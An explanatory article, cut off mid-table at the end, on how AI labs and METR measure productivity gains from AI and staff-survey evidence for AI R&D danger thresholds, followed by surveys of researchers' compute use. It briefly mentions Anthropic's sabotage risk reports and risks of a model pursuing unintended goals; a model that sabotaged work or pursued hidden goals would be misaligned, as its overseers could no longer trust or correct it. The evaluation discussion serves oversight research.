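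But nobody needed the dashboard. Without AI, she would have skipped it and spent all 40 hours on research. Her speed uplift was 1.9x, but she produced 36 hours' worth of useful work instead of 40, so her value uplift was 0.9x. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it quick.

When extra work has some value, as it usually does, the value uplift lies between two measures of speed. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half making code changes, with each document or change taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. She still divides her day evenly, so she completes four documents and eight changes instead of four of each.

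| What the engineer compares | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Time for her old day's work, without and with AI | 8 hours / 6 hours | 33% |
| Value of a day's work, with and without AI | √(4 × 8) / √(4 × 4) | 41% |
| Time for her new day's work, without and with AI | 12 hours / 8 hours | 50% |

The middle row assumes that the value of her day is the square root of documents times changes, so that a pile of one is worth little without the other. METR shows that the order of the three rows holds more generally:

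uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

It holds for people who choose their tasks well and know how much AI helps with each. The researcher with the dashboard didn't choose well, so her value uplift fell below the 1.0x that AI gave her on her old work.

The three measures also diverge as AI improves. If a code change takes five hours by hand and one with AI, the uplifts become 67%, 124% and 200%. Unless a survey specifies which comparison to make, the same engineer could honestly give any of these answers.

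### What 349 technical workers said

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. The survey tried to separate AI's effect on the speed of their work from its effect on the work's value. METR found many of them through GitHub, university directories and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so non-response bias could be large.

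The median respondent to METR's survey reported a speed uplift of 3x. METR also asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. The first question was how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The third was what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answered two months to the first question should have answered half to the third, but the answers to these two questions didn't match as METR had expected.

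Otherwise the answers were fairly consistent. The three value measures were moderately correlated, and METR removed only ten of the original 359 respondents for answers that made too little sense, though its cut-off was lenient. Only about a third of respondents had no warning signs in their answers. The most common problem was that the shares of working time they reported added up to far more than 100%.

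At least one of these answers may be consistent but wrong. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Developers in the trial, which took place around that time, had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, a factor of about 1.3 (1/0.76). METR instead measured a slowdown, with a factor of 0.84 (1/1.19). The survey's respondents were different people doing different work, so their memories may be accurate. But their agreement with the trial's developers isn't evidence of that accuracy, because those developers were wrong.

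METR's own employees reported lower value uplift than any other group. METR leans weakly towards the view that their knowledge of the 2025 trial led them to give lower, more accurate answers. It also suggests that they may have lowered their answers too far, do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps more.

More survey questions couldn't settle whether the employees had corrected their answers by the right amount, because that depends on how much AI helps them. A separate study by METR comes closer to measuring this. It used 5,305 transcripts of work that seven of METR's technical staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same tasks without AI. METR compared these estimates with the time the staff actually spent and found time savings of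 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

When METR asked several of the staff for their own estimates, all of them gave lower figures than the AI-based method did. The AI's estimates were probably too high. In most of the 34 cases where METR could compare them with human estimates, the AI had predicted a longer time than the human did. The transcripts also left out meetings and other work the staff did without Claude Code. If a person works four hours at 4x and spends four hours in meetings at 1x, the overall speedup is 2.5x. METR therefore treats the estimated time savings as a rough upper limit on how much AI helped.

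### The people who claimed 10x

Seven respondents to METR's survey answered 10x or more on at least two of the value questions, and METR examined each case in detail. It could see public work that two of them had done with AI, and it is confident that both overstated the gain in value, or at least that no such gain was visible. It doubted two others because their descriptions of what AI could do for them didn't match its own impression of the tools. It believed that a fifth respondent's agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work, but thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

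These cases are weak evidence about the other 342 people. The highest answers in any survey are the most likely to be exaggerated, because an upward error can be what makes an answer one of the highest. METR also made these judgements itself, without a measurement to compare them with. But it thinks respondents in general might have given lower figures if they had thought about the questions for longer.

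### How much to discount a claimed speed-up

The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. That factor is a poor basis for correcting other claims, such as by reducing the survey's 3x to 2x. It comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools on projects they knew very well, and the Copilot trial gives no reason to expect the same error elsewhere. The developers in the 2025 trial were also judging a fixed list of tasks, while the survey's respondents may have been thinking of work they would never have done without AI.

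The trial shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them any time, even after using it for weeks. A self-reported gain of 20% is therefore weak evidence of any gain. A claim of 3x is harder to dismiss, because the person would have to be wrong by a factor of three for AI to have made no difference. The trial found no average error that large, but nobody has repeated it with people who believe they are three times as fast.

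The newest comparison comes from METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. Meanwhile, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

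The employees may have exaggerated, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the staff polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. Both figures could be right if, for example, half the time needed to improve a model is work that AI makes 12 times as fast and the other half is waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten. The total time would then fall to 0.5/12 + 0.5, or 54% of what it was, and the company would move 1.85 times as fast.

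Estimating the speedup from how much people produce also requires guesswork. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but if AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, much of the increase comes from longer code.

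## Can a staff survey show that a model is below a danger threshold?

Anthropic also asks its staff whether a new model could take over a colleague's whole job, which is a harder question than how much faster AI makes them. It has used the answers to decide which safeguards a model needs. Until early 2026, its safety policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reached if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that the company could no longer assess new risks in time. If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing unintended goals and explain how it had reduced them.

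### When the tests stopped helping

At first, Anthropic could mostly rely on automated tests. It gave each model several research problems and set a bar for each problem, often based on what a human expert had achieved. The results below come from Anthropic's *System Cards*, the technical documents it publishes with its models, for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026).

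| Test | Bar | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4x | 3.0x | 16.5x | 34x |
| Speed up a kernel, a small program that runs a chip's core calculations | 100x | 73x | 252x | 427x |
| Score on scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.355 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Write a compiler (share of complex checks passed) | 90% | 9% | 69% | 66% |

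Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold on the compiler task and on the hardest version of a forecasting problem. But Anthropic concluded that most of its tests no longer gave useful evidence and that it would probably stop running them.

These tests are reassuring only when a model fails them. A junior researcher can do the tasks, so a model that can't do them can't replace a junior researcher. A model that passes may or may not be able to, because the job also involves working for weeks on a vague problem, noticing when a plan has gone wrong and cooperating with colleagues. Anthropic could have built longer tests, but thought that a representative set of tasks might cost more and be less informative than studying what its models did for its own staff. The survey was a first step towards doing that.

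### From supporting evidence to main evidence

| Model | Staff asked | How Anthropic chose them | Could the model replace an entry-level researcher? | Reported productivity gain | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4 | A few technical staff | None thought so | Not given | Supported the tests |
| Opus 4.5 | 18 | Mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | None thought so, though two called it nearly a replacement | Median 100%, mean 220% | Used alongside tests that had just reached their bars |
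| Opus 4.6 | 16 | From general research and maintenance roles too, not mainly heavy users | Five did not answer "unlikely" at first; none thought so after a follow-up, by Anthropic's account | Median 100%, mean 152% | Main evidence |

A gain of 100% means people thought they were twice as productive. Before answering the first two surveys, participants spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work and keeping notes. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 survey and recommended that in future Anthropic describe more clearly what access participants had to the model and for how long.

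Anthropic surveyed a broader group for Opus 4.6 because heavy users may have the jobs that AI automates most easily, but it conceded that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. The change also makes the surveys hard to compare. The mean reported gain fell from 220% to 152%, although Opus 4.6 was in most respects the better model, and Anthropic linked the lower figures to the change of sample. The share of people who think a model could replace a researcher could fall for the same reason.

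For the first two surveys, Anthropic decided in advance that a model would count as below the threshold if fewer than half the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's work and the median productivity boost was below 3x. It set no such rule for Opus 4.6, but expected a model past the threshold to get many positive answers across most areas of Anthropic's research.

Opus 4.6 would have passed the old rule even on the first answers, since five out of 16 is 31% and the median boost was 2x. But this mainly shows how lenient the rule was. If 40% of a company's researchers thought that a model could replace an entry-level colleague, few outsiders would consider it settled that the model was below the threshold.

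### Checking only the worrying answers

Anthropic asked participants to allow for three months of improvements to Opus 4.6's scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. It contacted the five people who hadn't answered "unlikely" because several had given other answers that didn't fit with their answer to this question. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reported very little benefit from using it.

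It is sensible to check worrying answers for mistakes, but people who answered "unlikely" can make mistakes too. Rechecking only the worrying answers can lower the count but never raise it. Suppose that four of 16 people really think a model could do the job, but one of them misreads the question and answers "unlikely". Two of the other 12 make the opposite mistake, so the first count is five. If the company rechecks only those five, it finds two mistakes and reports three. If it rechecks everyone, it reports four, which is correct.

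METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Anthropic said in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected because one of the five never answered the question directly. It suggested reporting that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR removed this objection from its final review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

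Anthropic's system card is more mixed than "none of 16" suggests. It says some respondents felt Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools. This doesn't necessarily contradict the headline result, since such tools might take longer than three months to build. But it suggests that some of the "no" answers reflected limits in the available tools rather than in the model.

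### What "unlikely" left out

The lowest answer participants could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 45% or 0.1%. A company that wants to show that a risk is very low needs to tell these cases apart. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

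Participants could also see what the survey was for. Its title included "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for the level of safeguards in question, and its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The label above the most important question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so participants could easily tell which answer the company expected.

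METR thought this framing could make people understate what the model could do, but had no evidence of how much the framing had changed the answers. AI Impacts randomly splits its respondents between different wordings, but its samples are much larger. Splitting METR's 16 people between two wordings would have left eight in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

METR classed the framing, the follow-up and the small sample as minor problems. It was more concerned about the 50% option and about whether people can answer such questions accurately at all. Its doubts came partly from developers' wrong estimates in its 2025 trial. METR especially doubted that people who hadn't spent much time with a model could judge the most it could do with better tools.

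Better scaffolding can make a large difference to a model's performance. On the kernel test, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190x speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427x with an experimental one. To answer the survey question, participants had to guess whether three months of scaffolding work would also fix the weaknesses they had noticed, such as losing track of large codebases and failing to revise plans when new information came in.

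### Why METR agreed anyway

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, months after the public release, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other internal data. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report.

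The months of public use came too late to help Anthropic decide whether to release the model. They show that the decision was probably right, but not that the survey was a good basis for it, since a decision based on weak evidence can still turn out well.

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. It requested no redactions. It also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. But a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish has a reason to soften its criticism. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

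Anthropic's decision also depended less on the survey than it might appear. The company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and the security measures that the threshold required were in place. So if the 16 participants were wrong, Anthropic had already taken the main steps that a different answer would have triggered. It also admitted that its case for the model being below the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model, and expected that models would probably cross the threshold soon.

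### What no "yes" among sixteen people can show

Suppose a fraction *p* of all the technical staff would say that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. If a company picks *n* of them at random and they answer independently, the chance that nobody says yes is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The largest *p* that such a result leaves reasonably open is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

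For 16 people, this gives a 95% upper limit of 17%. If 17% of the staff thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20. The same approach works for other results.

| Result | Share of all staff who might say yes |
|---|---|
| None of 4 (Opus 4) | Up to 53% |
| None of 18 (Opus 4.5) | Up to 15% |
| None of 16 (Opus 4.6, as reported) | Up to 17% |
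| 1 of 16 (if the person who never answered directly meant yes) | Up to 26% |
| 5 of 16 (the first answers) | Up to 55% |
| None of 59 | Up to 5% |

The survey result for Opus 4 couldn't rule out that most of Anthropic's researchers would have said yes, though this was unlikely given the tests at the time.

These limits are also too optimistic, because Anthropic didn't choose people at random and colleagues don't form their opinions independently.

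Surveying more staff would solve only part of the problem, because the survey measures their opinions rather than the model's ability. If Anthropic asked every employee and nobody said yes, it would know what its employees believed, but they could all be wrong.

It is hard to tell whether staff would overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities. The developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them, and the same mistake in a staff survey would cause false alarms, which are safer than missed warnings. But models have usually reached high scores on tests sooner than AI researchers and forecasters expected, and judging what a model could do with three months of better scaffolding is partly a forecast. The two errors might cancel out, but a company can't count on that.

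Specific failures are better evidence than staff impressions that a model can't do a job. When Anthropic examined how its staff used Opus 4.6, it found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Reviewers can inspect a failed task and have the model retry it with better tools, which they can't do with an employee's impression that the model lacks "taste".

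### A new threshold for Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic changed the threshold in its policy from whether a model could replace a junior researcher to whether AI could compress two years of AI progress into one. The new threshold covers a danger that METR thought the old argument left out. If AI did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, progress could become much faster even if people still chose what to study.

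Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed in a system card under this policy. In the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the model didn't reach the new threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend would suggest, which Anthropic attributed to causes other than AI speeding up the company's research.

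Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's objectively scored tests, so Anthropic relied more on performance trends and staff reports. It described the trends as noisy and backward-looking, and the reports as subjective and "not necessarily reliable". The outside evidence that had reassured METR about Opus 4.6 didn't exist for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for cybersecurity work.

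Staff typically reported that Mythos Preview made them about 4x as productive. Anthropic took this figure seriously and considered it consistent with its own experience, but estimated that AI was still well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

### Ryan Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, thinks the answer depends on what staff meant by 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he complains that the public knew almost nothing about the survey's questions or how long people had spent answering them. He lists several meanings that "productivity uplift" could have:

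- **Serial speed-up:** AI is worth as much as having every employee do four hours of work in one, at everything from programming to meetings.
- **Parallel speed-up:** AI is worth as much as having four times as many similar employees.
- **Current work:** without AI, last week's work would have taken four times as long.
- **Share of work:** AI does some fraction of the work, such as writing 75% of the code.

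A serial speed-up of 4x is much more valuable than a parallel one. Suppose a researcher has to run ten experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. If she thinks and works four times as fast, she finishes the human part of the project in a quarter of the time. Three extra colleagues could check her work or start other projects, but they couldn't begin the tenth experiment before the ninth was finished. The "current work" meaning can also exaggerate AI's value, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

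Greenblatt then takes the most demanding meaning, a serial speed-up of 4x, and calculates how much faster AI would progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so working four times as fast doesn't produce results four times as fast. He models the pace of research as

research progress = (serial speed-up)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so if people and compute both quadrupled, research would go four times as fast. If people worked four times as fast but compute stayed the same, research would go only about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55).

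Better research is only one source of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't directly enlarge. The overall pace is therefore

(2/3 × 2.1) + (1/3 × 1) ≈ 1.75

By this calculation, AI progress could be 1.75 times as fast if staff really were working at 4x. That is less than a doubling but close to one, whereas Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. In Greenblatt's formula, a serial speed-up of about 5.3x would be enough to double the pace, and 40x would make progress more than five times as fast. He adds that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put the speed-up needed for a doubling at around 8x.

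Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponent, and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. His formula gives quite different results across that range.

| Serial speed-up | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.09x | 1.18x | 1.24x |
| 2.5x | 1.21x | 1.44x | 1.60x |
| 4x | 1.34x | 1.75x | 2.09x |

With an exponent of 0.7, staff working at 4x would already have pushed Anthropic past its threshold. For 40x to correspond to a doubling, as Anthropic's estimate suggests, the exponent would have to be about 0.25, outside Greenblatt's range. Anthropic may have used a different model or treated the survey as a loose measure of enthusiasm that doesn't match any of his definitions. He asks the company to explain which of these it did.

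Greenblatt guesses that the serial speed-up was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and doesn't believe it was anywhere near 4x. He thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question carefully would give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If he came to believe the 4x figure, his median forecast for AI that can automate coding would shorten from four years to about 1.3 years.

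He calls his guess low-confidence, and he didn't base it on a measurement. Outsiders therefore had to choose between an informed person's estimate and the results of a survey whose wording they couldn't see. Both are compatible with Anthropic's conclusion that progress was less than twice as fast. But at 1.55x the model would be far below the threshold, while at 4x it would be close to or past it, depending on an unknown exponent.

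Greenblatt also objects to how Anthropic explained the unusually large improvement in Mythos Preview. Anthropic argued that even if AI had caused the improvement, earlier models would have been responsible, since staff had only those while developing it. Greenblatt considers this only a minor to moderate problem, but thinks the argument is backward because if weaker models had already sped up progress noticeably, a stronger one should do so even more.

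### What the amount of code suggests

In a July 2026 analysis, Kwa estimates the speed-up from the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code instead. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In his simplest model,

researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This model treats coding and other research work as only moderately able to replace each other. Kwa finds that the true speed-up barely changes if more code is instead assumed to be useless without more time to think about it, because the eightfold increase in code also has to be explained.

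| How easily code can replace other work | Speed-up in coding needed to explain 8x the code | Share of time now spent coding | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less easily (elasticity 0.5) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| More easily (elasticity 2) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If extra code is worth little without other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend most of their day coding, and a smaller speed-up would explain the increase.

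The result depends more on whether eight times as much code contains eight times as much useful work. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, and when Kwa allows for this, he gets a speed-up of 2.3x to 2.7x. AI may also make code longer: in METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers Kwa could compare wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task with AI. With a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's real increase is only about 4.4x, and the estimated speed-up falls to between 1.8x and 2.1x.

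Kwa's central estimate remains about 2.5x. His METR colleague Nate Rush thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that around half of it might have very little value, leaving perhaps 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's simplest model would turn that into a speed-up of √2.5, or about 1.6x, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. The agreement isn't strong evidence for either figure, because Rush's numbers were illustrative rather than measured.

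Kwa's estimate also doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about the threshold. In Greenblatt's formula, a researcher speed-up of 2.5x makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Kwa himself puts the speed-up needed for a doubling at about 3.5x. His figure is lower than Greenblatt's 5.3x because he applies the threshold to research alone, leaving out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. Anthropic's phrase, "the overall pace of our AI progress", fits Greenblatt's version better.

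But Kwa doesn't find this reassuring, because the threshold counts only the acceleration that comes from AI, while computing power is tripling every year. He calculates that if compute grew eightfold within two years and researchers became 3.5x as fast, research would be going about five times as fast by the time AI's contribution reached 2x. Until then, a company could correctly report that it was below the threshold.

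### Measuring the work instead

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index relies on an AI's judgement of work done by AI instead of on employees' impressions.

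It is also hard to convert a share of the work into a speed-up. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and people spent no time on that part, they would finish in 74% of the time, a speed-up of 1.35x. The actual speed-up could be lower because supervising Claude takes time, or higher because Claude can also do useful work that people would never have had time for. The index may show that AI's role is growing quickly, but it can't show by itself whether progress has doubled.

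OpenAI and Google DeepMind have relied more on tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined the "High" level for AI self-improvement as the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Its system cards that year compared models with this level mainly by testing them on tasks such as reproducing research papers and its own engineers' code changes. Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 used RE-Bench, on which the best AI had passed expert level by the end of that year. These tests are more objective than a survey, but once models pass them, they can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, which is the problem that led Anthropic to ask its staff.

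OpenAI has since begun to report how its agents do on real research work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. A company can count such interventions in its records, and an outside reviewer with access to those records could check the count.

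## How well do researchers know their own compute use and needs?

Computer clusters and cloud services log their use, so a researcher's compute use should be easier to measure than how much AI speeds up her work. But surveys often mix four different questions about compute, and only one has an answer that someone could look up.

| Question | What could check the answer |
|---|---|
| How much compute do you use? | Logs and bills |
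| How much do you want? | What people request or buy when compute has a price |
| What would you do with more? | An experiment that gives extra compute to some researchers at random |
| What holds your field back? | Nothing directly, since nobody can rerun a decade of research with less compute |

A PhD student might keep four GPUs busy all year and want sixteen because she is tired of waiting for results. With sixteen, she would mostly repeat her experiments more often, which would make her papers slightly more convincing. She might also think her field's real problem is bad data. These answers are consistent, but she could count as short of compute in one survey and as not limited by it in another.

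### The Georgetown survey

The most detailed survey dates from June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, ran it to find out whether AI researchers agreed with politicians that compute was the key to progress. CSET published a report in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods and results for an academic audience.

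CSET collected the addresses of 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences. Most of them were academics, so CSET added 3,894 people from LinkedIn who had AI job titles or technical jobs at AI startups. The survey was answered by 533 people, and 410 completed it. Two-thirds of those 410 worked in academia and 29% in industry.

If CSET wrote to everyone on its lists, its response rate was 1.7%, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023, so almost any of its results could have been different if everyone had replied. The direction of any non-response bias is also hard to guess, because researchers who are short of compute have the most reason to answer, while people who run huge training jobs at companies may not be free to discuss them. CSET collected another 47 answers through its own contacts and found that including them didn't change the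 main results, but that group is too small to show what the 98% who didn't reply would have said.

### Hours, dollars and chips

To measure use, CSET asked people about their most compute-intensive project of the past five years and let them answer in dollars or GPU-hours (one GPU running for an hour). Only 261 people gave a cost and 332 gave GPU-hours. Among industry researchers, 18% gave neither, as did 9% of academics. Some may have had to keep the figure secret, but others probably didn't know it.

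Academics reported spending significantly less on compute than industry researchers, but the two groups did not differ significantly in GPU-hours. Gelles and colleagues trust the hours more, because academics often use machines that their university has already paid for, so they may report a cost of $0. Cloud companies also give universities discounts.

But GPU-hours don't account for how good the GPU is, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledge. If a company's chips are five times as fast as a university's, the company gets five times as much compute from the same number of GPU-hours. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later examined 5,889 conference papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. Academic and industry papers typically used similar numbers of GPUs, but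 companies dominated the upper end of the range when the team measured how many calculations the chips could do per second.

CSET's highest answer category, "more than 500,000 GPU-hours", was also too broad to describe that upper end. A company that runs 10,000 GPUs for 90 days uses 21.6 million GPU-hours, but would give the same answer as a project one-fortieth the size. When CSET compared how worried people were about compute, it merged this category with the one below it, which began at 50,001 GPU-hours. The finding that industry and academia use similar amounts of compute therefore applies to ordinary research projects, and provides very little evidence about the companies that build the largest models.

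### Is talent scarcer than compute?

CSET's main conclusion was that a lack of talent or data constrained most researchers more than a lack of compute did. It based this on several survey questions, which varied in quality.

When asked what had mattered to the success of their most significant project, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, 52% rated large amounts of compute that highly, and 51% rated unique data that highly. The comparison is lopsided because every project needs some skill, but only some need *large amounts* of compute or *unique* data. Respondents were also rating their own talent, and few people would say their best work required none.

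Respondents also said what they would buy first if the budget for their current project doubled. About 52% chose to hire someone, and about a fifth chose compute. This question gives respondents less room to flatter themselves, since they would be hiring other people. But Gelles and colleagues got the 52% by adding two answers, "hiring researchers" and "hiring more programmers or engineers". If respondents split evenly between them, each got about 26%, only a few points more than compute.

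CSET's best evidence comes from asking respondents how often in the past two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project for lack of compute, data or available researchers, because the question covers real events and uses the same wording for all three resources. Respondents rejected and abandoned projects significantly less often for lack of compute than for lack of data or researchers. They also revised projects less often for lack of compute than for lack of data, but about as often as for lack of researchers.

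Respondents who used a lot of compute were more worried than others about having enough in future, and they more often changed their plans because they lacked it. Academics who used the most compute were the most worried of all. Across all respondents, however, 43% had never rejected a project because of insufficient compute.

Researchers choose their subjects partly according to how much compute they have access to, which helps explain why those with the most compute felt the greatest need for more. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), two members of the CSET team say the level of concern among academics was low because those with little compute had already settled into areas where they didn't need much. One respondent wrote of deliberately picking projects that a lack of compute wouldn't block, and thought there were "several lifetimes worth" of them.

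This makes the survey a poor measure of how much research the shortage prevents. A researcher who gave up training large models in 2018 for lack of compute and switched to small ones could truthfully say in 2022 that compute wasn't a problem, and her answers wouldn't show the work she would have done. The academic results also leave out people who left academia to get more compute, though there may not be many of them. According to *AI innovation race*, a summary of the CSET report by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 35% of academics said better computing resources would be a significant factor in a move to industry, and 70% said the same of pay.

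### Have you dropped an experiment?

A survey from the previous summer seems to contradict CSET. Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, surveyed 312 people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. When asked whether, in the past year, a lack of compute had prevented them from running experiments important to one of their projects, 57.4% said yes and 36.2% said no.

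NLP research used unusually large amounts of compute, so NLP researchers may really have lacked compute more than the people CSET surveyed. But the two questions could also give opposite impressions of the same people. Suppose everyone in a department dropped ten experiments last year, six because nobody had time to run them, three for lack of data and one for lack of compute. All of them would say yes if asked whether they had dropped an experiment for lack of compute, but they would all name a shortage of people if asked what limits them most.

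CSET's results are mixed on how much a lack of compute holds researchers back. Only about a fifth of respondents would have spent extra money on compute first, but 76% had revised a project at least "sometimes" because they didn't have enough. When CSET asked which government resources would be useful, 268 people chose compute, more than chose data or technical staff. Only grants, which researchers can spend on anything, were more popular, with 325.

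A ranking doesn't show how close the second choice was to the first, and a team that cancelled an afternoon's test would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question as one that abandoned a year's work. Surveys could better measure how much a compute shortage hurts a team by asking about trade-offs, such as how much of next year's salary budget the team would give up for twice as many GPUs.

Whether a researcher has enough compute also depends on what other people do. In Lee and colleagues' survey, a third of respondents said they often or always felt that the research community would have valued their work more if they'd had more compute, for example by accepting a paper instead of rejecting it. These researchers may have enough compute to answer their scientific questions but not enough to satisfy reviewers who have seen bigger experiments. Researchers at small companies had among the fewest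 GPUs in the survey but reported the least trouble running their experiments.

### A few people with most of the chips

Lee and colleagues also asked how many GPUs were available to each person. Of the 229 who answered, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, and together they had 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey. The average was about 49 per person, but almost nobody had around that number.

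With a distribution this skewed, a survey can estimate what a typical researcher has but not how much compute the field has in total. The best-equipped respondent reported 3,000 GPUs, more than a quarter of all the GPUs reported. If that person had not answered the survey in July 2021, the average would have fallen from 49 to about 36, while the median would hardly have changed.

Newer figures for the typical researcher are also modest. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers on foundation models also used a median of four GPUs, but a mean of 46.

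The CSET results may be out of date. Gelles and colleagues thought that the heavy compute demands of foundation models affected only a small minority of researchers. Papers about these models then rose from 2% of accepted papers at eight large conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Most of these papers study or adapt a model that someone else trained, so the rise doesn't mean that a third of researchers now need thousands of GPUs. But more researchers than in 2022 probably work on subjects where extra compute would help, and nobody has repeated CSET's questions to find out.

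### What authors remember and what they print

Hao and colleagues came closest to checking researchers' answers about their own compute use. They surveyed 229 first authors about the compute used for 312 papers and compared the answers with the disclosures in those papers.

Often there was nothing to compare. Going by the rates in the study, 60% of the papers whose authors could state the number of GPUs didn't give it in print, and 89% of those whose authors could state the GPU-hours left that out. (Hao and colleagues write that 172 papers did contain the number of GPUs. But 288 authors reported a number and an AI model found one in only 116 of the papers, so 172 is probably the number of papers that lacked it.)

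For 140 papers, they had both a printed figure and the author's answer.

| Author's answer compared with the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More GPUs than the paper states | 65 | 46.4% |
| The same number | 54 | 38.6% |
| Fewer GPUs | 21 | 15.0% |

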